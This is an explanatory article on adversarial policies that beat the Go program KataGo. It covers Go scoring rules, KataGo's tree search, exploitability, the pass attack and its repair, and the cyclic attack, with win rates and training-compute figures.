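# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs and the attempts to patch them

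## Go, KataGo and what it means to exploit a player

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. Computer programs overtook the best human players in the second half of the 2010s. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors did so first, followed by open-source programs built with the same approach. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced one of these, KataGo, which soon became the strongest open-source program.

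Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained small networks solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries play Go so badly that amateurs beat them, but they won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at settings far above human level by steering it into blunders. A way of playing that wins by provoking an opponent's mistakes with legal moves, without general skill, is called an adversarial policy, and the program under attack is called the victim. KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested his repair and two others, and beat all three with newly trained adversaries.

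### The rules

Stones never move once they are on the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

A small position in the corner shows when a group is dead. Let A1 be the corner point. White has stones on A2, B2 and B1, which form one group around the empty point A1. Black has stones on A3, B3, C2 and C1, all part of a strong position. White's only liberty is A1, and Black can play there at any time. The new stone has no liberties of its own, but it takes White's last one, and capturing the white stones gives it liberties. White cannot prevent this, since a white stone on A1 would only fill the group's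 own last liberty. The group is dead even if Black leaves it on the board for another hundred moves.

Suppose Black surrounds a White group on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1, with A1 and C1 empty. To capture the group, Black would have to fill both empty points, but a stone on either one dies without capturing anything. Each of these points is an eye, and a group with two eyes cannot be captured. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing some of the stones surrounding it. If two groups without eyes enclose each other, each side races to capture the other first, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

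Captures can also produce loops. In a ko, one player captures a single stone, and the opponent could immediately capture the capturing stone and restore the earlier position. The players could repeat this forever, so the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. Longer loops are also possible, so most rule sets add a superko rule against repeating any earlier position. Positional superko forbids repeating an arrangement of stones, while situational superko forbids it only if the same player is also to move.

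A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two consecutive passes end the game. The experiments score the final board by the Tromp-Taylor rules. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) words these rules to keep the logic as simple as possible. Each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for every empty point that reaches only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of adjacent empty points connects it to a stone of that colour. White also receives komi, a compensation for moving second, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 6.5 points.

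At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them, whereas a computer applying Tromp-Taylor counts every stone left on the board. If both players pass with the first corner position still on the board, White scores four points in it (three stones and A1) that human players would have given to Black. If Black had captured the stones first, Black would have scored all four points, a swing of eight. Black can lose even more points to a lone white stone in the middle of a large black area, because the empty points around it then reach both colours and count for neither player. So a player who is far ahead by human reckoning can lose by passing too early.

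KataGo's version of the rules softens this by removing enemy stones, before counting, from territory that is pass-alive, meaning it would stay safe even if its owner passed for the rest of the game while the opponent kept playing. The game also ends as soon as every point on the board is pass-alive. A group with two completed eyes meets this test, but a group that could easily make two eyes and has not yet done so does not, so the rule would not help Black in the corner example if Black's position were of that sort. KataGo's training varied the scoring, ko and suicide rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as an input. According to Wang and colleagues, this modified Tromp-Taylor set was at least as common in the training games as any other combination, so KataGo should be strongest under it.

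### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network's policy head outputs a probability for each legal move, and its value head estimates who will win. Other heads predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point. They speed up learning but play no part in choosing moves. The network is convolutional, so it builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, layer by layer. Since distant parts of a Go board can affect each other, Wu added layers that compute averages and maxima over the whole board and pass them back to the local computation.

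KataGo can play straight from the policy head, a setting that amounts to one visit per move and that the attack papers call "no search". Normally it searches first. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position through repeated playouts. A playout starts at the root and walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}.$$

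Here $V(c)$ is the average predicted result over all positions examined so far below $c$, from the perspective of the player to move. $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy head gives to $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier playouts through $c$. The sum runs over all moves $c'$ available in the position, and $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's paper. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high $P(c)$ and shrinks as $N(c)$ grows, so the search also tries moves it has so far neglected. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most playouts. The number of positions it examines per move is its visit count.

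This rule delays the search of moves to which the network gives a low probability. A move without playouts has no $V(c)$ yet, so Wu substitutes the average value of the parent position, minus 0.2 times the square root of the total probability of the moves already tried. If the network gives one move 70 percent and all playouts so far have gone there, with a steady value, a second move with a probability of 1 percent is first tried after about 360 playouts. With a probability of 0.1 percent, it is first tried after about 24,500. These figures are rough, and real searches have more than two moves in play, but they show that search depends on the network both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions that result. If the network gives a move a low probability and also misjudges the position that follows, extra playouts help only slowly.

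The network learns from self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. After a game, training adjusts the policy head towards the search's distribution of playouts and the value head towards the actual result. Search usually improves on the raw policy, so this training tends to make the network slightly stronger, which improves the next round of search. Wu mixed random noise into the root probabilities, at a weight of one quarter, to give unexpected moves a better chance of being explored. In his main run, a new network replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. That run took 19 days on at most 28 processors and produced 4.2 million games.

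Later networks come from a much longer training run on computers contributed by the public. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest well-tested network of 2022 and estimated that its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, a GPU-day being one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 processor. Tseng and colleagues accounted for the heavier search in the later part of the training and estimated 21,681. The same attack therefore uses a smaller share of the victim's training compute by the second paper's estimate than by the first's.

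### How strong KataGo is

Both papers express strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected average score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one. Both take professionals' ratings from goratings.org, where the highest rating any human had reached as of May 2024 was 3,877.

| Network | Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Estimate by |
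|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 8 | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| 2022 | 512 | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 4,096 | about 5,124 | derived from Tseng and colleagues |

The last figure comes from the 5,017 rating of a later, defended network, which Tseng and colleagues rate 107 points below the 2022 network at the same visit count.

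These numbers are estimates, not the results of rated games against professionals. They start from ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals when it searched 80,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues assumed it would beat the best human, then rated 3,845, at least 90 percent of the time, and so rated ELF at least 4,245. Its final version was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395, and the best network of the original KataGo paper was about as strong. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against this older KataGo network at 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points behind. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds roughly another 834 points, by extrapolation. Subtracting both from 4,395 leaves 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

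This is a long chain of inference, and some steps are weak. Winning 20 games out of 20 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true win rate as low as 83 percent. The method also depends on strength being additive, so that a program's margin over one opponent can be calculated from its margin over another. Tseng and colleagues based their ratings on the same figure of 2,738, so an error in it would shift every row of the table. Some independent support comes from the online server KGS, where a slightly earlier KataGo network, playing without search, ranked among human players who belong to Europe's top 100.

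At 64 visits, the December 2023 network is rated only 74 points above the best human rating in history, well within the method's error. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network leads by more than 1,200 points and would remain far ahead even if there were a large error in the anchor. Whether a program with such weaknesses should be called "superhuman" is a separate dispute.

### Exploitability

A rating describes how a player does against the opponents it happens to meet. Exploitability describes how it does against the opponent that suits it least. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $u(\sigma,\pi)$ be the expected payoff of an opponent who plays strategy $\sigma$ against a player with strategy $\pi$. Let $v$ be the most that an opponent can secure against perfect play. Then

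$$\mathrm{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma,\pi) - v.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats them every time. A player who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Playing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to 0. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play would not need to randomise. But with roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, nobody can compute perfect play or the maximum in the formula.

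Researchers can train a particular opponent and measure its score. The formula takes the maximum score over all opponents, so any single opponent's score is a lower bound on that maximum. If colours alternate and draws are excluded, $v$ is 0, and an adversary that wins a share $w$ of its games shows that exploitability is at least $2w-1$. A win rate of 97 percent therefore gives a lower bound of 0.94 out of a possible 1. A failed attack gives no comparable upper bound, because a better adversary may exist that nobody has trained. A patched program that beats every known adversary may therefore still be exploitable.

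There was a fair theoretical reason to expect self-play to find and fix such weaknesses by itself. In fictitious play, an idealised scheme that George Brown described in 1951, each side repeatedly plays the best reply to the record of the other side's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the record contains too much rock, the best reply is paper, which then enters the record and reduces rock's share. As the record grows, each new move changes it less, so the swings get smaller. In zero-sum games, the averages provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own. A strategy in such a pair has an exploitability of zero.

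Without the long record, the guarantee no longer holds. A learner that trains only against its latest version moves from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor in every game and would easily pass a test like Wu's 100 wins out of 200, yet exploitability stays at its maximum. KataGo's training is less naive than this but still some way from the ideal. It makes small improvements where the theory calls for exact best replies. It learns from a moving window of recent data, which held about 22 million of 241 million samples at the end of Wu's run. It also mostly sees positions that arise when two copies of the same player play each other, so positions that both copies avoid hardly appear in the data.

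Before the attacks, it was unclear how much this should matter for a strong Go program. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer in real games as skill increases, which would make them mostly a problem for beginners. Wang and colleagues found a cycle near the top of the skill range, in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. They treat such a cycle as the sign of a genuine exploit, because without it an opponent that beat KataGo might simply be the better Go player.

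### What the attacker may do

Results like these depend on the threat model, which defines what the attacker is allowed to do. Here the adversary plays as one of the two players and may only place stones or pass. It cannot add extra stones to the board or tamper with the position that the victim sees, as some earlier attacks on game-playing networks did. It also has what the papers call gray-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position, without limit, and see the output. It uses this during its own tree search to predict the victim's replies. It cannot see the network's weights or use them to compute which changes would hurt the victim most. The victim does not learn from its losses, so the adversary can reuse a trick that works.

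These conditions fit anyone who can run a copy of a program, whether open-source or commercial. They limit an attacker of KataGo more than reality does, since its weights are free to download, so an attack that succeeds without them is more telling. The assumption most favourable to the attacker is that the victim is frozen and can't learn from its losses. A human professional who lost a large group to a strange trick would presumably not keep falling for it.

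Wang and colleagues also tracked how much computation the adversary used in training and during play. Without a limit on computation, anyone could "attack" KataGo by training another version of it for longer until it was stronger.

### Average case, worst case and robustness

The Elo table measures average-case performance, which is the player's expected payoff over opponents drawn from some distribution $D$, while the exploitability formula measures worst-case performance, which is the lowest payoff that any permitted opponent can hold the player to. A program can gain a thousand Elo points without any change in its worst-case performance if $D$ lacks the opponents that would exploit it. Robustness means good worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable place to look for robustness because the programs are far better than people on average, an adversary has only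 a limited set of moves each turn, and playing well need not conflict with resisting attack, since the game is already adversarial.

Perfect play is too high a bar for any practical test, so they propose three definitions that ask for less.

The first is human robustness, which is defined using an imaginary, all-knowing observer who watches the program and may hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer can find no moments at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome, which in Go means winning instead of losing. The observer picks the moments because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's failures or outplay it everywhere. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones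 that are already dead, which usually wastes a move but could occasionally spoil an adversary's plan. The set of opponents must also be limited, because one could always invent an opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human.

Training-compute robustness at level $p$ is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games, while using no more computation per move than the program does. At $p = 0.1$, the adversary has to win at least 90 percent of games. Any actual attack gives only an upper bound on the computation needed, for the same reason that it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. At the 50 percent level, the computation needed is at most what the program's own training took, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent, which would win half the games. Tseng and colleagues therefore often report an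 attack's training compute as a share of the victim's. An attacker who could copy the weights would reach 50 percent without any training, so the measure only makes sense under gray-box access or less.

They call their last definition, inference-compute robustness, more speculative. It measures how quickly the program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more, and the overall figure is the slowest rise across all adversaries. For comparison, they have the program play a copy of itself whose visit count stays fixed. If the program needs much more extra search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy, it is poor at correcting its mistakes by searching longer.

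A program can fail some of these tests and pass others. For example, an adversary that takes little compute to train and loses to any amateur may beat the program only when the program searches fewer than a few thousand positions per move. Against that adversary, the program is not human-robust and takes little compute to attack, but it recovers with more search.

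## Training an opponent to beat KataGo, and the pass attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) first described their attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the 2023 paper. The basic idea came from simulated robotics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained simulated humanoids to beat one fixed opponent in a shared environment. The adversaries could not tamper with what the victim perceived and could only move their own bodies, but that was often enough to disturb the victim's movements and win. The victims performed well below human level, though, so more capable players might not have had the same weakness.

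Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on Go in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. The opponent won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits. The replica had never played KataGo or a person, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through other programs and AlphaGo's match against the professional Lee Sedol. Their estimates ranged from roughly the 300th-best human to slightly better than the best, depending on the comparison.

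A third group, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), attacked single positions in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They inserted one or two extra moves that should not change the right continuation, and KataGo then blundered. Wang and colleagues considered this threat model unrealistic because nobody can insert moves into a real game. An adversary has to reach a strange position by playing one move at a time while the victim responds.

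### Victim-play and the curriculum

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own turns, since training on the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim. Otherwise the training resembles KataGo's. The adversary searches 600 positions per move, and its policy head learns from the search while its value head learns from the game results. Its network has 6 blocks of 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks of 256 in KataGo's 2022 network. About a third of the training games were on the full 19 by 19 board, and the rest were on smaller boards.

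The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's would have violated the gray-box condition, and the copy might have become a slightly better Go player without finding any particular weakness. But a random player loses practically every game against a strong opponent, and the value head can't learn from results that are always the same. KataGo's auxiliary heads help because they predict the final score and the owner of each point, which vary between lost games, so the adversary can learn something about Go from its defeats.

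The adversary also trained on a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. KataGo's developer has published networks from throughout its training, and Wang and colleagues used these checkpoints as the steps. For the first attack, they began with checkpoint 127, the strongest of the 20-block networks, and went through checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469 to checkpoint 505, the 2022 network. The adversary moved on to the next victim each time it won more than half its games. All the victims played without search.

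When the researchers later attacked a repaired KataGo, they started much lower, at checkpoint 39. Once the adversary reached the 2022 network, they raised the threshold to 75 percent and began to increase the victim's search to 2 visits, then 4, then 8, reaching about 131,000 in the final run. An adversary that started against a victim at that level would have had almost no wins to learn from.

### Searching with a model of the victim

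Ordinary tree search favours moves that the searching program's own network rates as good for whichever player is to move. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy of the program. An adversary that searched this way would predict that the victim would avoid any trap its own network could detect, so it would seldom set one.

On the adversary's turns, the adversarial search picks moves by nearly the same PUCT rule as KataGo. On the victim's turns, the basic variant, called S for "sample", runs the victim's network on the position and draws a reply at random according to the policy head's probabilities. Unlike KataGo's search, it leaves unfinished positions where the victim is to move out of its averages and counts, probably because the adversary's network never trains on the victim's turns, so its estimates there would be poor.

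A small example shows the difference. Suppose the adversary can choose between a trap and a quiet move, and positions are valued from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After the trap, the victim can pass, which lets the adversary win (1), or capture some stones, which leaves the adversary nearly lost (−0.9). After the quiet move, every reply leads to −0.5. The adversary's network assigns equal probability to the pass and the capture, but the victim's policy head gives the pass 90 percent. For simplicity, both searches stop after the victim's reply and average only the values of the positions reached there.

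Ordinary search first tries each reply once. From the victim's perspective, passing is now worth −1 and capturing 0.9. With $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 1.1$, each reply also gets an exploration bonus of

$$1.1 \times 0.5 \times \frac{\sqrt{2}}{1+1} \approx 0.39,$$

so the pass scores −0.61 and the capture 1.29. The third playout goes to the capture, and so does every later one until more than 50 have passed through this position. After ten playouts, the trap has an average value to the adversary of $(1 - 9 \times 0.9)/10 = -0.71$.

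Variant S draws the replies from the victim's policy head instead. In a typical sample of ten, the victim passes nine times and captures once, so the trap is worth $(9 \times 1 - 0.9)/10 = 0.81$. Suppose both searches have made ten playouts for the trap and ten for the quiet move, and the adversary's policy head gives these moves probabilities of 30 and 70 percent.

| | Ordinary search | Variant S |
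|---|---|---|
| Playouts where the victim passes | 1 | 9 |
| Playouts where the victim captures | 9 | 1 |
| Average value of the trap | −0.71 | 0.81 |
| PUCT score of the trap | −0.58 | 0.94 |
| PUCT score of the quiet move | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The next playout goes to the quiet move in ordinary search and to the trap in variant S. The two searches use the same rules of Go and the same values for final positions, and differ only in how they predict the victim's reply.

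Variant S predicts correctly when the victim plays without search. If the victim searches a little before moving, it captures nine times out of ten and the trap is worth −0.71, but Variant S still rates the trap at 0.81 and plays it. Variant R, for "recursive", corrects this by running a separate search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, with the victim's own network and visit count. Because the search is partly random, Variant R can still predict the wrong move in a particular game, but it has the right probabilities.

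An adversary that simulates the victim's search and examines 600 positions needs up to about 4,800 network evaluations per move against a victim with 8 visits. Against a victim with thousands of visits, this usually takes too much computation to be practical. The adversary can reduce the computation by simulating the victim with fewer visits than the victim really uses. S++, a refinement that takes less computation, corrects a smaller mismatch between the simulated victim and the real one. By default, KataGo averages its network's predictions over the rotations and reflections of the board, and S++ does the same when it models the victim.

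Timbers and colleagues had already used the opponent's policy in the adversary's search. Wang and colleagues added variant R and included old checkpoints in the curriculum. They do not claim a conceptual breakthrough, and they find the results striking largely because the method is so simple.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained for 34 million time steps over 20.4 GPU-days, using 0.13 percent of the computation that went into the 2022 network. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network playing without search. But it had become so specialized that by the end of training it won only about 22 percent of games against checkpoint 127, a weaker network it had beaten earlier in the curriculum.

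The adversary encloses an area in one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, but scatters stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and Tromp-Taylor scoring treats every stone still on the board as alive.

An invented position, with numbers close to the averages Wang and colleagues measured, shows how large a loss this can cause. Black, the adversary, has enclosed 116 points in a corner, 25 with black stones on them and 91 empty. Another 30 black stones are scattered over the rest of the board among 54 white stones. The remaining 161 empty points all connect to stones of both colours.

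| | Black (adversary) | White (KataGo) |
|---|---|---|
| Stones on the board | 55 | 54 |
| Empty points reaching only this colour | 91 | 0 |
| Komi | 0 | 6.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor score | 146 | 60.5 |
| Score with the 30 scattered stones removed as dead | 116 | 251.5 |

Black wins by 85.5 points, although White would win by 135.5 if the players first removed the dead stones. KataGo's version of the rules removes enemy stones only from pass-alive territory, and White's area is not yet pass-alive. White could fix this by playing on and capturing the dead stones.

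In a sample of 250 games between the adversary and KataGo's 2022 network playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the 3 in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. If the adversary had then passed, KataGo would have lost by an average of 86.3 points.

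A neural network could predict the outcome fairly well. On the adversary's second-to-last move, the adversary's network had a mean squared error of 3.18, against 49,742 for KataGo's, which corresponds to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges these positions because they barely resemble those in its self-play games. That would fit the smaller adversary network's accuracy, since it had trained on thousands of such positions.

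Hand-written strategies can also exploit part of the weakness. Wang and colleagues tested a few, including one that places stones at random along the edge of the board and passes when that would win. Against the 2022 network without search, it won 45 percent of its games as White, mostly because of komi. Checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to this strategy and to one that plays random legal moves anywhere. The trained adversary did far better against the 2022 network, winning with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

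A small amount of search protects KataGo from the pass attack. When the 2022 network used 8 visits, the adversary won 15 percent of games with variant S and 88 percent with variant R. The gap shows that much of variant S's failure came from mispredicting the victim's replies rather than from a lack of opportunities to exploit. More search by the adversary did not make up for these mispredictions. At 16 visits, even variant R won only 8 percent of games because most of the opportunities had gone.

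### The scoring objection

Human players would have removed the dead stones before counting, and by that convention KataGo would have won the games it lost to the pass attack. Some observers suspected that it passed because it had learned, or been configured, to play in this more human way. KataGo does have such an option, which encourages it to pass once the game looks nearly over.

Wang and colleagues reply that this option was off. They ran most of the games with a program-versus-program match command that does not support the option. KataGo therefore lost under the rules they had set for it, which it had also trained on.

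The researchers also tried the attack with KataGo's human-style passing option on. One of them, who ranks below 20 kyu and is close to a beginner, imitated the adversary against a KataGo bot on the Go server KGS and won by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor scoring. The same person could not make the attack work against KataGo as configured in the main experiments. Human-style passing therefore makes KataGo easier to beat in this way, but it cannot explain the trained adversary's wins.

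The reply refutes the claim that the experiment was set up unfairly. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the failure doesn't matter. A program can judge the fate of every stone correctly and still handle the end of the game badly, in which case the mistake concerns a formality of computer play and is little evidence about KataGo's understanding of Go. The comparison with people still counts against KataGo, however. Capturing the stray stones before passing takes no great skill, and the researcher who had imitated the attack also beat the adversary overwhelmingly under Tromp-Taylor scoring.

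### How the claims changed between 2022 and 2023

The early versions of the paper reported different win rates against victims that used search. At the NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety, Wang and colleagues reported winning more than 50 percent of games against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search. In a version with the same title at the conference's deep reinforcement learning workshop, they put this figure at more than 80 percent. The first full version included win rates at both levels, for different amounts of search.

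| Version | KataGo without search | KataGo with search |
|---|---|---|
| Safety workshop, 2022 | more than 99% | more than 50%, "near-superhuman" |
| Reinforcement learning workshop, 2022 | more than 99% | more than 80%, "near-superhuman" |
| First full version, 2022 | 999 of 1,000 | 80% at 32 visits and up to 54% at 64 visits (variant S) |
| Conference version, 2023 | 1,047 of 1,048 | 15% (variant S) or 88% (variant R) at 8 visits |

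The adversary had to search 4,096 positions per move to reach the 54 percent win rate. The term "near-superhuman" came from Wang and colleagues' 2022 estimate that KataGo at 64 visits was comparable to the best human players. In the conference version, the pass attack was much weaker against search and failed against KataGo at 32 visits. It still worked at 8 visits, where KataGo's estimated rating is 3,063, hundreds of points below the best humans.

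The paper's title nevertheless changed from "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman", because the paper now included a second attack that worked even when KataGo used far more search. The pass attack on its own supports only the older title, since it shows that a network of roughly professional strength can lose almost every game to a player that a beginner can beat.

### The pass-alive repair

To test whether early passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that after the search it sets the probability of passing to zero. KataGo can still pass when it has no legal moves, or when its only legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory.

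An area counts as pass-alive territory only if all the owner's groups around it are pass-alive and at most one point in it does not touch such a group. The second condition keeps the opponent from building a living group inside, which would need two eyes and so at least two points that don't touch the owner's groups. KataGo already included David Benson's 1976 algorithm, which finds pass-alive groups exactly without using the neural network.

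The repair also forbids KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory. Without that restriction, a program that is not allowed to pass could fill its own eyes until it lost a group that had been safe.

The pass attack lost all 1,600 games against the repaired program, which confirms that it had won through early passes. If the adversary had had another way of winning, it should still have won some games.

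The repair probably weakens KataGo slightly in ordinary play, by about 30 Elo points. Against the original, the repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. Two equally strong programs would rarely produce a combined result this lopsided. One possible cause of the weakness is seki, a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. Both sides should leave a seki alone, but a program that isn't allowed to pass eventually runs out of other moves. The repair is also a nuisance for human opponents, since KataGo keeps playing long after the game is decided.

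A rule could stop this attack completely because the attack depends on a single action, passing, and a program can calculate exactly when passing is safe. The repaired KataGo passes only when it has nowhere left to play outside its own pass-alive territory, and the scoring rules remove any enemy stones inside that territory before counting, so it can't lose the game by passing too early. Because this follows from the rules of Go, it holds even against adversaries that nobody has trained yet, which test games could not guarantee.

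Benson's algorithm cannot settle most of what KataGo has to judge, because it recognises only groups that need no further defence, and most groups in the middle of a game need some. KataGo relies on its network and search to judge whether those groups will survive. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a way to exploit a weakness in that kind of judgement, now known as the cyclic attack.

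## The cyclic attack

The pass-alive repair left KataGo's network unchanged, and Wang and colleagues used the same method as before to train a new adversary against the repaired program. After 545 million time steps of training, the adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo's 2022 network, which played with the repair but without search. The adversary gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected set of stones that forms a closed ring, and then captures the whole ring. A cyclic attack is any strategy that works this way and succeeds because the victim misjudges the ring's safety.

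### How the strategy developed

Rings appeared late in the adversary's training. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied sample games taken at intervals of about a tenth of the run. In the earliest games, the adversary beat checkpoint 39, the first and weakest victim in its curriculum, through captures that the victim failed to prevent, but Pelrine found no consistent plan behind them.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had learned a strategy that beat the 2022 network when that network played without search. It got the victim to build one large group with few liberties and surrounded the group with kos and single stones in atari. The victim often then filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary captured the whole group on the next move. The group sometimes formed a ring but usually did not. The strategy won almost no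 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

The adversary switched mainly to rings at around 270 million training steps but still did poorly against victims that used search until nearly 500 million. Pelrine attributes this to the number of moves between the victim's last chance to save the group and the capture. If the capture comes one move after the mistake, even a short search finds it. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves. The adversary produced such gaps regularly only towards the end of training, as the curriculum increased the amount of search the victim used.

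Meanwhile, its results against checkpoint 39 got worse. That weak network makes many needless defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. A stronger program skips defensive moves it evaluates as unnecessary, so it lacks this accidental protection.

The cyclic adversary trained against the repaired program, but its success does not depend on the repair. It won all 1,000 games against the original 2022 network playing without search. Another adversary did learn to exploit the repair. Wang and colleagues started its network from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint, and it learned to set up sekis in which the repaired program had to make the losing move because it could not pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, whereas the repaired program played on and would have lost by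 25.5. This adversary lost to the original program.

### One game in stages

Pelrine, who is ranked 6 dan according to the project website's *Game analysis* page, annotated a typical win. KataGo, with the repair and 1,600 visits per move, plays Black against the adversary.

White's moves are poor from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90 percent, and Pelrine agrees that a human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage in a high-level match. At move 20, White starts to build a small square group in one quadrant of the board. This group would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of White's moves.

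At move 74, White begins to use the "dead" stones for an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it leads KataGo to form an isolated, ring-shaped group in the top left, while other white stones gradually close in from outside. The ring now has white stones both inside and outside it. To survive, it must make two eyes, connect to another black group, or capture some of the stones around it. If White captures the ring first, the small group inside is no longer surrounded and survives.

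KataGo can still save the ring on move 189 with a simple move, and would then win by a huge margin. According to Pelrine, any human at KataGo's usual level would find this move easily, and even someone who had played for a few months might. KataGo plays elsewhere, after which the ring cannot escape, and losing it takes KataGo from a winning position to a losing one. Play continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the deficit.

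The adversary also builds rings in games that it loses. Pelrine examined ten losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but gave KataGo time to save it. Some of these errors came from variant S, which predicted KataGo's replies as if it played without search, and so failed to predict the defence. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have recognised the danger, but these moves are also normal when tidying up a won game.

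The attack needs space. On smaller boards, the adversary builds rings and wins only if the board is at least 12 by 12.

### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

| Version of the 2022 network | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Repaired | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
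| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% |

Most games end in a lopsided score because the adversary either captures a large group or has given up most of the board for nothing. *Cyclic attack*, the project's page of game records, lists eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

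Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, more than a hundred times as much computation as the pass attack. This was about 14 percent of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate for the 2022 KataGo network, or about 10 percent by Tseng and colleagues' later, higher estimate. Much of it went into the final stages of the curriculum, where the victim searched the most, so the adversary played less than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo. A checkpoint trained for 750 GPU-days already won 65 percent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. One trained for 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6 percent of KataGo's training computation, won 94 percent.

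The adversary beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, examining over 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary. Against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. More than 600 visits did not help and may have hurt, which suggests that the strategy depends little on looking far ahead during the game.

### Whether more search solves the problem

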